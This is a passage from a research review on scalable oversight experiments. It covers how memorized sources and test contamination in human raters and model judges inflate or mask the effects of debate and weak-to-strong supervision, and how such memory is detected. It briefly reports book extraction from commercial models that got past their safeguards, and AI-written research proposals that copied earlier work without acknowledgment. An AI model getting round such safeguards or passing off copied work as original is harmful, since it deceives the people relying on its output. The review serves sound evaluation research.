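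A direct test would be to give the same instructions and the same true but unsupported claims to raters who know the subject and raters who don't. If the first group accepted more of the claims as supported, the difference would measure how far raters fail to set their knowledge aside. Support is also the wrong criterion for many tasks, because a medical or legal answer can match its source perfectly and still be wrong.

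### When recall looks like originality

In all of these cases, a rater who knows less is less exposed to the bias. But when judging whether an idea is new, a rater who hasn't read the earlier work will give a model credit for inventing something it copied.

Earlier evaluations had asked experts how novel and feasible research ideas written by language models were. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to look for similarities between existing work and 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. The experts concluded that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched it step by step, or borrowed significantly from it, all without acknowledgment.

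With only 50 documents, the statistical uncertainty runs from about 14% to 37%. The true rate could be higher, since experts can only report the overlaps they find. It could be lower, because people told to look for copying may see it in ordinary similarities, a form of the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found in people checking a model's answers. Human researchers borrow from each other too, so the figure alone doesn't show that models are worse.

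It also doesn't show that the models were remembering their training data. A research agent with a search tool could have found the earlier paper and copied it, or a model could have had the same idea independently, as researchers sometimes do. But if the method is already in print, a rater who scores it as highly novel is mistaken, whether the model memorized it, looked it up or arrived at it alone.

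Automated checks cannot yet replace well-read raters. The documents in the study passed the plagiarism detectors built into the systems that wrote them. Gupta and Pruthi also ran controlled experiments in which a language model deliberately plagiarized ideas, and automated detectors were inadequate at catching it. Software easily finds similar wording, but a paraphrased method may share hardly any words with the original.

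Researchers running an experiment on judging research ideas therefore can't avoid the effects of familiarity by recruiting people who know nothing about the field, as they can in a hidden-passage experiment. They could instead use two groups, one to search the literature for earlier versions of each idea and the other to judge whether the idea is likely to work. The first group could still identify famous methods, but an expert's recognition of a method wouldn't raise its feasibility score.

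## How a model's memory of the source is detected, and what it does to scores

Researchers can ask a person whether they have read a story, but a model's answer to that question is unreliable. Researchers instead have to search the model's training data for the story or infer from its behavior whether it was trained on the text.

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as anything in the training data that gives a signal about the correct answer to a test item. By that definition, someone else's summary of a book contaminates a test of summarizing it, but the text of the book alone does not. A hidden-passage experiment needs a stricter standard, because a model trained on the story may be able to answer the questions even if nobody put them online.

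### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to look for the test material in the training data. Researchers typically search for runs of eight or more words or tokens that appear in both, and mark a test item as contaminated if they find one. They can then compare the model's score on the whole test with its score on the clean items.

Confirming that a model was trained on a source requires the training data, which the developers of most leading models keep secret. Public collections of web pages are a poor substitute. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) searched two of them, with more than 8 trillion tokens in total, for passages that commercial models had reproduced from copyrighted books. About 61% of the passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. Yet 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, two unauthorized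 collections of complete books. A search of the open web can therefore miss a book that a model was trained on in full.

Exact search also misses rewording. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a test question that asks for a tool that indicates air pressure. A model could learn the answer, "barometer", from a training question that asks which weather instrument measures air pressure, though the two questions share almost no phrasing. Hartill and colleagues instead used software that turns each question and answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored how similar the lists were. They treated a test item as safe only if its closest match in the training set scored below 60 out of 100 and shared no words with its answer. On DROP, a reading test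 that involves numerical reasoning, only 652 of 3,277 items passed. They compared the test only with the question sets used for additional training, not with the far larger body of text the model had learned from before that.

### Guessing a masked name

When the training data is secret, testers can look for knowledge that a model could hardly have acquired except from the source. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's models on 571 works of fiction. From each, they took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names. They replaced the name with a blank, told the model that it had seen the passage in training, showed it two solved examples, and required a one-word guess.

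In one passage, "[blank] and his family went to the farm" with seed-yams, hoes and machetes to begin planting after two or three heavy rains. A reader can tell from the wording that the blank stands for a man with a family, but not what his name is. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo", the main character of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*. A book's score is the share of its 100 blanks that the model fills correctly.

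Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would score 0.6%. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got every name wrong. A guesser with a 0.6% success rate would get five or more names right out of 100 less than once in 2,000 books, so even a score of 5% is good evidence that a model knows something about the book.

| Books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
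| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |
| Average, novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Average, science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Average, bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Average, Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |

The models scored higher on books that people quote often online. The correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results for phrases from the book was 0.74 for works published before 1928 and 0.37 for later works. QuALITY's stories resemble both high-scoring groups, since most are science fiction and they are free to read on Project Gutenberg. But the books with the highest scores are famous and most of the stories are not, so the group averages are weak evidence of whether a model has memorized the stories.

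The test would also be hard to run on a short story. A QuALITY text averages about 5,000 tokens, or 100 passages of 50 tokens, and only some of those passages will contain exactly one name. If 15 were suitable, a model that could correctly fill 10% of such blanks would get all 15 wrong about a fifth of the time.

A correct name doesn't prove that a model memorized the text word for word. GPT-4 might have inferred from the yams and the setting that the book was probably *Things Fall Apart*, and then named its hero. For an oversight experiment, this would still be prior knowledge. The test can also miss prior knowledge, because a model trained only on summaries may have learned how a book ends but not who is in a minor scene. Palavalli and colleagues note that nobody has established how well the test detects this kind of knowledge.

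Chang and colleagues then checked whether memory of a book helped with other tasks. They asked GPT-4 to guess a book's year of publication from a 250-word passage. It was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books with the highest masked-name scores and 14.5 years for the tenth with the lowest. A model that recognizes *Pride and Prejudice* can recall the date. They also asked GPT-4 to estimate how much time passes within each passage, which varies even within a book. Its estimates correlated better with human ones for the best-known tenth of books (0.50) than for the least-known tenth (0.27), but the difference was not statistically significant, and it almost disappeared when they compared the top and bottom fifths. Memory seems to help most when the answer is a fact about the book, as in many questions about plot.

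### Continuing a passage word for word

Another test gives the model part of a passage and checks whether it can produce the rest. Cooper and colleagues gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, p is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every 10 characters through the book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

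The method needs a copy of the book and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues ran it on books published after the models' training had ended. In one 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations fell short of the threshold by a factor of at least a trillion. High probabilities are therefore very strong evidence that a model has memorized a passage.

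A model can have memorized almost all of one book even when its average across many books is low. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but effectively all of *1984*. About 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay in passages that the model would continue correctly at least once in 100 tries, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. Experimenters therefore have to test a particular story to find out whether a model has memorized it.

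Commercial models can also reproduce long stretches of some books, despite safeguards meant to prevent it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and tried to obtain the rest, counting only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* novel with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

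These are extreme cases. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, yet most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the four models. None of the models could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may have memorized more or have better safeguards.

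### Why a model may know a plot it cannot recite

GPT-4.1 reproduced no long stretch of *A Game of Thrones*, but when Ahmed and colleagues asked it to continue from the opening, it retold the first scene in new sentences, using the book's characters and events. In its version, a pale shape slips between the trees and Ser Waymar faces the Others with his sword raised. They saw the same thing with every model and book they tested, though they only read samples and did not measure how often it happened.

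A model that gives each correct token a 60% chance will produce a particular run of 50 tokens about once in 100 billion attempts, so the continuation test will not detect its memory of the source. The model may still be able to summarize the plot in its own words, including who dies and why.

A model can also learn a plot without seeing the book. When Chang and colleagues searched the web for phrases from copyrighted novels, the most common sources included Goodreads, where readers post reviews and quotations, and study sites such as LitCharts, which has chapter summaries. A model trained on those pages could answer many questions about a novel even if the developer had removed every copy of the novel from the training data.

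A model may not reproduce text it has memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter, which is why it reproduced so little of the book. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row before further training, but afterward it and two other leading models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books.

Failure to recite a story is therefore weak evidence that a model judge hasn't learned its plot. The evidence is weakest for famous books, whose plots people discuss widely. For an obscure magazine story with no reviews or study guides, the text may be the only source, so a model that can't recite any of it is less likely to have learned the plot.

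### Comparing the original with a reworded version

A model that has seen a text during training should assign a higher probability to its exact wording than to a paraphrase with the same meaning. Testers can write several paraphrases of a passage and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each version. If a commercial service doesn't reveal probabilities, testers can show the model all the versions together and ask it which is the original, as in the Data Contamination Quiz.

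A test that looks for memory by checking whether a model prefers the original to a paraphrase needs a control, such as stories written after the model's training. Suppose the model prefers the original 70% of the time for an old story and 65% of the time for the newer ones. Then most of the preference comes from something other than memory. For example, the paraphrases may be clumsier than the author's prose.

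Min-K% Prob, another method that Palavalli and colleagues review, needs no paraphrases. It uses the tokens in a passage to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Unfamiliar text usually contains some very improbable tokens, and text from the training data contains fewer. All these methods detect memory of particular wording, so they can miss a model that learned the story from a summary or a reworded copy.

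### Answering with the source withheld

The most relevant test for oversight is to ask the model the experiment's questions without giving it the source. This requires only questions with known answers, not access to the training data or the model's probabilities. It can detect knowledge from summaries and reviews as well as from the source text.

As with people, hints in the answer options can raise the score, and false beliefs can lower it. To allow for hints, testers can replace the chance of a blind guess in the earlier formula with h, the same model's score on questions of the same kind about stories it cannot have seen:

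k = (N − h)/(1 − h)

Pang and colleagues' best model scored 43.3% on QuALITY without the stories. If it guessed correctly on 38% of the questions whose answers it didn't remember (h), rather than the 25% expected by chance, the estimated share of questions it answered from memory (k) would fall from 24% to under 9%.

The test can also miss a model's knowledge of a story if the question doesn't identify the story clearly enough. A question about why the captain lied to his crew could fit thousands of stories. But in a debate, a quotation might identify the story, and the model might then recall the answer. Testers can guard against this by adding the title, the author and a few quotations, provided the quotations don't give the answer away.

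### How much contamination raises a score

Measuring the effect of contamination directly requires training models on known amounts of test material. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). The training data was ordinary web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which contains 5,000 competition math problems with worked solutions. When tested, the models had to write out a solution to each problem.

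Scores changed little with ten copies or fewer, rose sharply at around 100, and reached the maximum with the most copies. For the largest model, 100 copies is about 2% of its training text. A commercial model trained on trillions of tokens would need far more copies to reach that share. But larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same number of copies, so neither 100 copies nor 2% is a safe threshold for other models.

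The gains came from memory of the exact problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even the most contaminated models did no better than clean ones. The largest model solved 0.04% of the reworded problems whether its training data contained 3,162 copies of the originals or none. These models had almost no mathematical ability, so they could do little except recite. A more capable model might learn a method from a leaked solution and apply it to a reworded problem, in which case rewording would not expose the contamination.

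Memorized solutions were also fragile. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, to the level of a clean model. One unlucky token can take the model off a long memorized solution, and it can't work out how to continue. Memory should be less fragile on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is only a letter or a few words. This is a concern for oversight experiments because most of them use such questions.

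A single copy hardly changed the scores, but it led the models to assign much higher probabilities to the solutions. Almost all the contaminated models gave the solutions higher probabilities than the researchers estimated a model could reach with unlimited training on clean text. A test based on probabilities can therefore detect contamination too slight to affect a score.

### A model trained on the test questions

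Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, deliberately contaminated Llama 3.1 8B by training it further on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then tested it on the same 50 questions, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%. By the earlier formula, with u = 50%, the extra training supplied k = 64% of the answers.

The model then debated the same questions. One side received the official answer and defended it, while the other had to propose and defend a different one. A judge model that did not have the official answer picked the winner. The contaminated version won 46% of its debates against the original Llama. Against the much stronger DeepSeek V3, it won 16%, compared with 17% before the extra training.

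Cao and Zhao conclude that the training improved the model's memory without improving its understanding. The results fit this, but they show only that the model got no better at debating. Each pair of models had about 100 debates, so the difference between 46% and 50% could easily be chance. The largest change was against DeepSeek V3, in debates where the model had to attack the official answer. Its win rate there fell from 12% to 6%, a difference of about three debates.

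The rules also remove most of the benefit of knowing the answer, since the model that defends it is given it anyway. Memory could even handicap the opposing model, because a model trained to give the official answer then has to argue against it. Debate under these rules is a reasonable way to compare models on a test that may have leaked, but it does not protect an oversight experiment in which the judge has memorized the answers.

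### When contamination changes little

Hartill and colleagues report that earlier studies using overlap searches usually found only a small gap between a model's score on a full test and its score on the clean items, even when much of the test was in the training data. Sometimes the model scored higher on the clean items.

Such results may mean that the contamination was harmless, or that the search missed much of it. Suppose memory adds 20 points to accuracy on contaminated items, and a search finds all of these items, which make up 30% of the test. The model will then score 6 points higher on the full test than on the clean part. Now suppose half of the supposedly clean items are also contaminated, by reworded copies the search missed. The gap shrinks to 3 points, although contamination now inflates the overall score by 13 points instead of 6.

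Palavalli and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the contamination themselves. They further trained GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on test material for summarization and question answering, sometimes with the text reworded or partly removed. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same amount of similar material that was not in the test. They then trained all these models for the task in the ordinary way.

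In most cases, training on similar material helped as much as training on the test itself, so much of the apparent benefit of contamination came from exposure to that kind of text. In the summarization tests, models trained on the correct summaries without the articles did worse than models with no extra training. However, GPT-2 Large is small by current standards, and larger models memorize more. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far more of one book than the 8B version.

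Higher scores after extra training can also reflect real learning. Hartill and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of question sets and another on the same mixture plus exercises in simple numerical reasoning. They compared the two on test items whose answers the added exercises could not have revealed. The second model scored 9.0% higher on DROP and 25.7% higher on ROPES, a test of reasoning about short passages. Because both models answered the same items, differences in item difficulty can't explain the gap.

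### Memory in the model being supervised

Contamination can also make a supervisor look better than it is. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels often became more accurate than their supervisor. If the strong models had already learned the task from human-written text (pretraining leakage), the labels only needed to indicate which existing skills to use.

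One of the tasks Burns and colleagues used, SciQ, consists of simple science questions. They think it highly likely that the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 series included similar questions in some form. They expect this leakage to help most when researchers prompt the strong model instead of training it, but they did not test this. Abilities that a model developed without human examples may be harder for a weak supervisor to bring out.

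Their chess results show how existing ability can be mistaken for successful supervision. The models' original training included chess games, and they could solve some puzzles without any supervision. In some cases, training by a much weaker model made a strong model worse. The "performance gap recovered" metric doesn't show this, because it compares the trained model with its supervisor and not with its own earlier score. Suppose the supervisor scores 40%, the strong model scores 60% before training and 58% after it, and training on correct answers would bring it to 80%. The gap recovered is 18/40, or 45%, even though training on the weak labels lowered the model's score. Reporting the strong model's accuracy before training would prevent this mistake.

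Burns and colleagues also checked whether weak supervision could work without leakage. They used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to supervise models trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The stronger models became much more accurate than AlexNet, although they had never seen an example of the classification task. So leakage isn't necessary for a weak supervisor to succeed, at least with images. The experiment doesn't show how much leakage contributed to the results with language models.

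In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of partly trained versions of two families of language models. Early versions failed to outperform their weak supervisors, but the models gained this ability fairly abruptly as their original training continued. Yao and colleagues also proved, for a simplified mathematical model, that a student starting from random settings can't learn certain difficult concepts even from correct labels, while a student whose earlier training has brought it close enough to the concept can learn from flawed labels.

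This shows that the original training matters, but not which part of it. As training continues, a model both sees more examples of people doing the task and gets better at language in general. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one without any text in which people perform the task, and compare how much each gained from the same weak supervisor.

Similar doubts apply to sandwiching. Bowman and colleagues used MMLU questions, which come largely from practice tests, and multiple-choice questions are common on the web, often with their answers. They expected the model to draw on specialist knowledge from its original training. But if it had seen the same questions, or close variants, participants only had to get it to repeat an answer that a person had already written. That wouldn't work for questions beyond every human expert, because nobody will have written the answers.

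## Model judges that may remember the source

A model judge may be able to recall a story during a debate even when researchers leave it out of the prompt. If the developer trained the model on the story, some of it may remain in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is why Michael and colleagues warned in a 2023 footnote that it might be "difficult to guarantee" that model judges "do not use prior knowledge of the story".

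The risk is greatest when the judge and the debaters are copies of one model. Khan and colleagues ran some debates this way, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was the text in their prompt. If the model already remembered the story, that advantage would disappear.

Confidence is also a worse sign of whether a judge knows the story when the judge is a model. Human judges who gave both answers a probability near 50% probably didn't know the story. But when Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its decision with more than 98% confidence. Later models may have another advantage. Michael and colleagues released their debates as a dataset for training models, so a judge trained on it could have seen people argue about the same questions.

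### What a naive score of 48% rules out

The naive model judges that Khan and colleagues used to check for contamination scored 48%. Accuracy was 54% with consultancy, 76% with debate and 92.5% when the judge could read the story. Using the unrounded debate score of 75.6%, the performance gap recovered is

(75.6 − 48)/(92.5 − 48) ≈ 62%

For consultancy it is about 13%. The paper's figure of about 60% for debate comes from a larger set of 400 questions, while these scores come from only 47.

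A model that remembered most of the stories, and could tell from each question which story it was about, would have scored far above 50%. The check is much less able to detect partial memory. With 47 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the true naive score could be as high as 62%, which is what a judge would score if it knew 24% of the answers and guessed the rest. Even then, debate would have produced the right answer on about 68% of the questions the judge didn't know, so the main result would still hold.

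The average also gives little information about any single story, because each of the 47 questions was about a different one. If the model had memorized four of the stories and guessed on the other 43, its expected score would rise only from 50% to 54%. No one could identify those four from the answers, because the model would also get about half of the others right.

Most hurried readers got these questions wrong, so the questions may contain misleading hints, which could hide more of the model's prior knowledge. If those hints would lower the score of a model with no prior knowledge to 40%, a score of 48% would imply that the model answered 13% of the questions from prior knowledge. This is speculative, because the human judges scored 60% without the text on other questions chosen in the same way.

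A naive judge also never sees the quotations, which might remind other judges of the story. The consultancy result is some evidence that this didn't happen often. Consultants quoted the story too, so a judge that recognized it and trusted its memory should have done well with them, but accuracy was only 54%. On the set of 400 questions, stronger judge models did clearly better with debate but hardly better with consultancy. If memory were the main reason for the improvement, it should have helped with both. It's still possible that judges remembered some answers but consultants persuaded them otherwise.

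### Debate with and without a hidden article

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. In three "extractive" tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five "closed" tasks, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and the judge saw the same material. The ninth task used questions with images.

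The hidden text matters more in some extractive tasks than in others. The judge needs it in the task that uses the QuALITY stories. A second task, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Kenton and colleagues note that models probably know many of the relevant facts, so the article may be unnecessary. The third task uses very hard science questions from the GPQA dataset, and its hidden text is an expert's explanation of the answer.

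All four judges were most accurate on the extractive tasks when they read the article themselves. The table compares debate with direct answering, in which the judge sees only the question and the two options.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, article hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
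| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate was significantly better than consultancy but not significantly different from direct answering.

Khan and colleagues had seen something similar when they used GPT-4 as both debater and judge and gave the judge the same information as the debaters. On nine of ten public benchmarks, debate was less accurate than the best of several ways of asking GPT-4 directly. They suggest that a judge with this information can rely on its own expertise and disregard the debate. That would explain why debate didn't improve accuracy, but not why accuracy fell.

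### Could leakage hide an advantage for debate?

The closed tasks come from public benchmarks such as MMLU, so the judges may have seen some of the questions in training. This could be one reason debate did little better than direct answering. A judge that remembers an answer gets the question right with or without a debate, so that question shows no difference between the two methods.

One reply is that leakage affects every protocol, probably to a similar extent, so it shouldn't favor any of them. Another is that no method came close to 100% accuracy, so there must have been questions the judges hadn't memorized, where debate could have helped.

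Neither reply settles the matter, because a judge's prior knowledge shrinks the measured difference between two methods, as it does with human raters. A judge that scores 80% when answering two-option questions directly is far from perfect, but it could know 60% of the answers and guess the rest. If debate raised accuracy on the unknown questions by 10 points, overall accuracy would rise by only 4. The five closed tasks had 640 questions in total, so the margin of error on the difference between two independent scores near 80% is also about 4 points. Asking the same questions under both methods reduces the margin, but a useful protocol could still look ineffective.

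Other results count against leakage as the main explanation. Leakage that shrinks debate's advantage over direct answering could erase it, but wouldn't explain why Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate than without it. Debate also beat consultancy on the same closed tasks. Leakage severe enough to hide debate's advantage over direct answering should have reduced its advantage over consultancy too, unless consultants persuaded judges to abandon answers they remembered.

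The same arithmetic applies to a judge that has never seen a question but can solve it. A small difference on the closed tasks is therefore not evidence that anything leaked. Kenton and colleagues instead suspect that the difference is small because developers train and select models for answering questions directly, while judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. They suggest training judges on debates, which would test this.

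To test the leakage explanation, researchers could ask the judge each question several times, with the options in both orders, and set aside the questions it reliably gets right. They could then compare debate with new direct answers on the rest. The answers must be new because the remaining questions were selected for the judge's earlier errors, so it will do better on a second attempt by chance alone.

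### Judges that start at 85%

By 2026, some model judges had so much prior knowledge that a debate could add little to it. The table shows how the commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges performed without instructions about what to believe. Like the human judges, these models had the same material as the debaters.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
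| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fall was larger but not quite significant (p = 0.068). Three small open-weight models all got worse, and one of them, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

GPT-5.2 had a net gain of 11 correct answers out of 198. The evidence is probably weaker than the p-value indicates, because the 198 judgments cover only 100 pairs of statements, most of them judged twice with the order of the arguments swapped. But GPT-5.2 started with only 30 errors, so the fall to 19 is a 37% reduction. Gemini 3 Flash's errors fell by 43%, from 14 to 8, though this was not statistically significant. The human judges in the same study made 28% fewer errors after debate. These two models therefore had a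 larger percentage reduction in errors than people did, but they made so few errors that chance could explain much of the difference.

A high starting score also gives a judge more to lose. Let N be its accuracy before the debate, r the share of right answers it keeps and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Its accuracy afterward is

Nr + (1 − N)c

The human judges kept 89% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 41% to about 57%. A judge with the same r and c that started at 85% would fall to 81%, even though the debate would have the same effect on each kind of answer. At these rates, any judge that started above 76% would lose accuracy.

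Claude Sonnet 4's fall to 79% is close to what this calculation predicts, so it doesn't show that the model is much worse than people at judging debates. The comparison is rough because many of the people's right answers were guesses, which should be easier to give up than a model's knowledge. The calculation could also help explain why debate made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate on closed tasks, and why debate did badly on the benchmarks that Khan and colleagues tried, where GPT-4's accuracy was usually above 70% to begin with.

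Researchers can lower the starting score artificially. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold true or false general beliefs, accuracy before the debate fell to between 50% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had gained nothing from the debate when it started at 92%, rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. GPT-4o also improved, from 53.8% to 60.9%. GPT-5.2 was the only model to gain significantly without the instructions, but it barely changed with them.

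A model that follows an instruction to believe something false still has its knowledge of the correct answer, unlike a person who holds the same false belief. When the model switches to the right answer, the debate may only have led it to stop following the instruction, without teaching it anything. These results are therefore weak evidence about how debate would affect a judge that doesn't know the answer.

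### Judging an answer instead of recalling one

The judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also sees everything, but its job is to label solutions to programming or logic problems as correct or incorrect. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, argues that the solution is right or wrong before the weaker judge labels it. Developers could use such labels as rewards for training the stronger model. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

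The judge can't have memorized the label, because the proposer writes the solution during the experiment. The judge may still remember a published solution to the same problem, which would help it spot mistakes.

Elasky and colleagues measured success with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything can't score well. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and didn't change it significantly in the other two. One of the three gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal didn't measurably improve the score.

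The judge's own ability didn't predict which pairings would benefit from debate. Judges could solve 12.5%, 28.8% and 65.2% of the problems unaided in the three pairings that benefited, and 52.0% and 59.0% in the two that didn't. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. They caution that five pairings are too few to establish this as a general rule.

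If they are right, a judge can know a lot and still benefit from debate, provided the critic knows more. But memory could also affect how much more the critic knows. If both models remember the published solution, the critic has little to add. If only the critic remembers it, the judge will learn it through the debate, and the gain will look like skill at finding flaws. Many programming-contest problems have published solutions, so this could happen in the programming tasks.

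### Film plots that GPT-4 recognized

Unlike these experiments, *Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) directly measured how much a judge's memory of a source changes its verdicts. GPT-4 read a film's synopsis, tried to name the film, and rated the plot from 1 to 10. The paper counted a film as memorized if GPT-4 named it correctly, and compared GPT-4's ratings with user ratings on IMDb.

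GPT-4 recognized 84.5% of the films. The Pearson correlation between its ratings and the IMDb scores was 0.68 for those films and 0.46 for the rest. Two measures that compare only the order of the films show a similar difference. Spearman's correlation was 0.72 for recognized films and 0.47 for unrecognized ones, and Kendall's was 0.59 and 0.36. Ignoring ties, the Kendall figures mean that GPT-4 put about 80% of pairs of recognized films in the same order as IMDb, but only 68% of pairs of unrecognized ones.

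The difference might not come entirely from memory, because films that GPT-4 recognizes are probably more famous, and famous films may have clearer strengths or more reliable scores. The paper provides a better test by making the same plots harder to recognize. A language model listed the names of characters and places and invented a replacement for each, and the researchers then substituted the new names. For example, Glenn and Iris Holland became William and Emily Thompson. The researchers didn't ask a model to rewrite the whole synopsis because it might have changed the story. In another version, the model also shortened the plot to its main events, which removed identifying details.

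| Version of the plot | Films recognized | Correlation, recognized | Correlation, not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Names changed | 57.5% | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Summarized | 27.0% | 0.62 | 0.23 |

Changing the names doesn't change the quality of the plot, so a judge rating only the plot should have stayed nearly as accurate. GPT-4 did so only for the films it still recognized. Weighting the two groups by size gives a rough average correlation of 0.65 for the original plots, 0.48 with new names and 0.34 for the summaries. Some of the drop from 0.48 to 0.34 may be due to detail missing from the summaries rather than GPT-4 failing to recognize the films.

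The fall from 0.46 to 0.22 among unrecognized films suggests that naming the film is too strict a test of memory. GPT-4 may have partly recognized some of the original plots, recalling that people liked the film without being able to give its title. The comparison isn't exact, because the unrecognized group grew to include films that GPT-4 had named from the original synopsis.

An IMDb score also reflects acting, directing and much else that isn't in a synopsis. A judge that sees only the plot should agree with it loosely, so a correlation of 0.68 is suspiciously high. This matters when researchers check a model judge against human ratings of well-known works and then use it on new ones. If the new plots resemble the unrecognized ones here, agreement with people could be half or even a third of what the researchers measured on the well-known works.

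Memory also biased GPT-4's choices between two plots. The paper made 200 pairs of films whose scores differed by at least one point and asked GPT-4 which plot was better. When GPT-4 recognized only one of the films, it chose that film more often than the film actually had the higher score. The excess was 22 percentage points with the original plots, 28 with new names and 40 with summaries. The first figure comes from only 18 pairs, but the last comes from 68. The paper suggests that GPT-4 relied more on memory when the shortened text gave it less information. An experimenter who used such a judge to compare a famous story with a new one would therefore get a result biased toward the famous story.

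Even when GPT-4 recognized neither film, it chose the summary with the higher score in 66% of 47 pairs, compared with 75% when it recognized both. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 also gave the same answer 85% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two plots, so it was not just guessing.

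## New and unpublished texts

A rater has to know a novel to judge whether a summary of it is faithful. Raters who know a famous novel are the easiest to find, but a language model has probably been trained on famous novels too, along with study guides and essays about them, so its summary may repeat what other people have written about the book. Researchers therefore look for texts that raters know but the model wasn't trained on.

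Oversight experiments need raters who don't already know the answers, whereas a rater who checks a summary against the whole book is more like the expert in a sandwiching experiment. Old, widely available texts are a problem in both kinds of study because the summarizer or a model judge may remember them.

Models' prior knowledge is a serious problem for BookSum, a widely used collection that pairs famous books from Project Gutenberg with summaries from study-guide websites. In *BOOOOKSCORE*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the opening words of several of these summaries, and it completed them.

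### Books newer than the model

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, as an attempt at scalable oversight. The model summarized passages of about 600 tokens, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. During training, people compared each summary only with the text the model had summarized, so nobody had to read the whole book.

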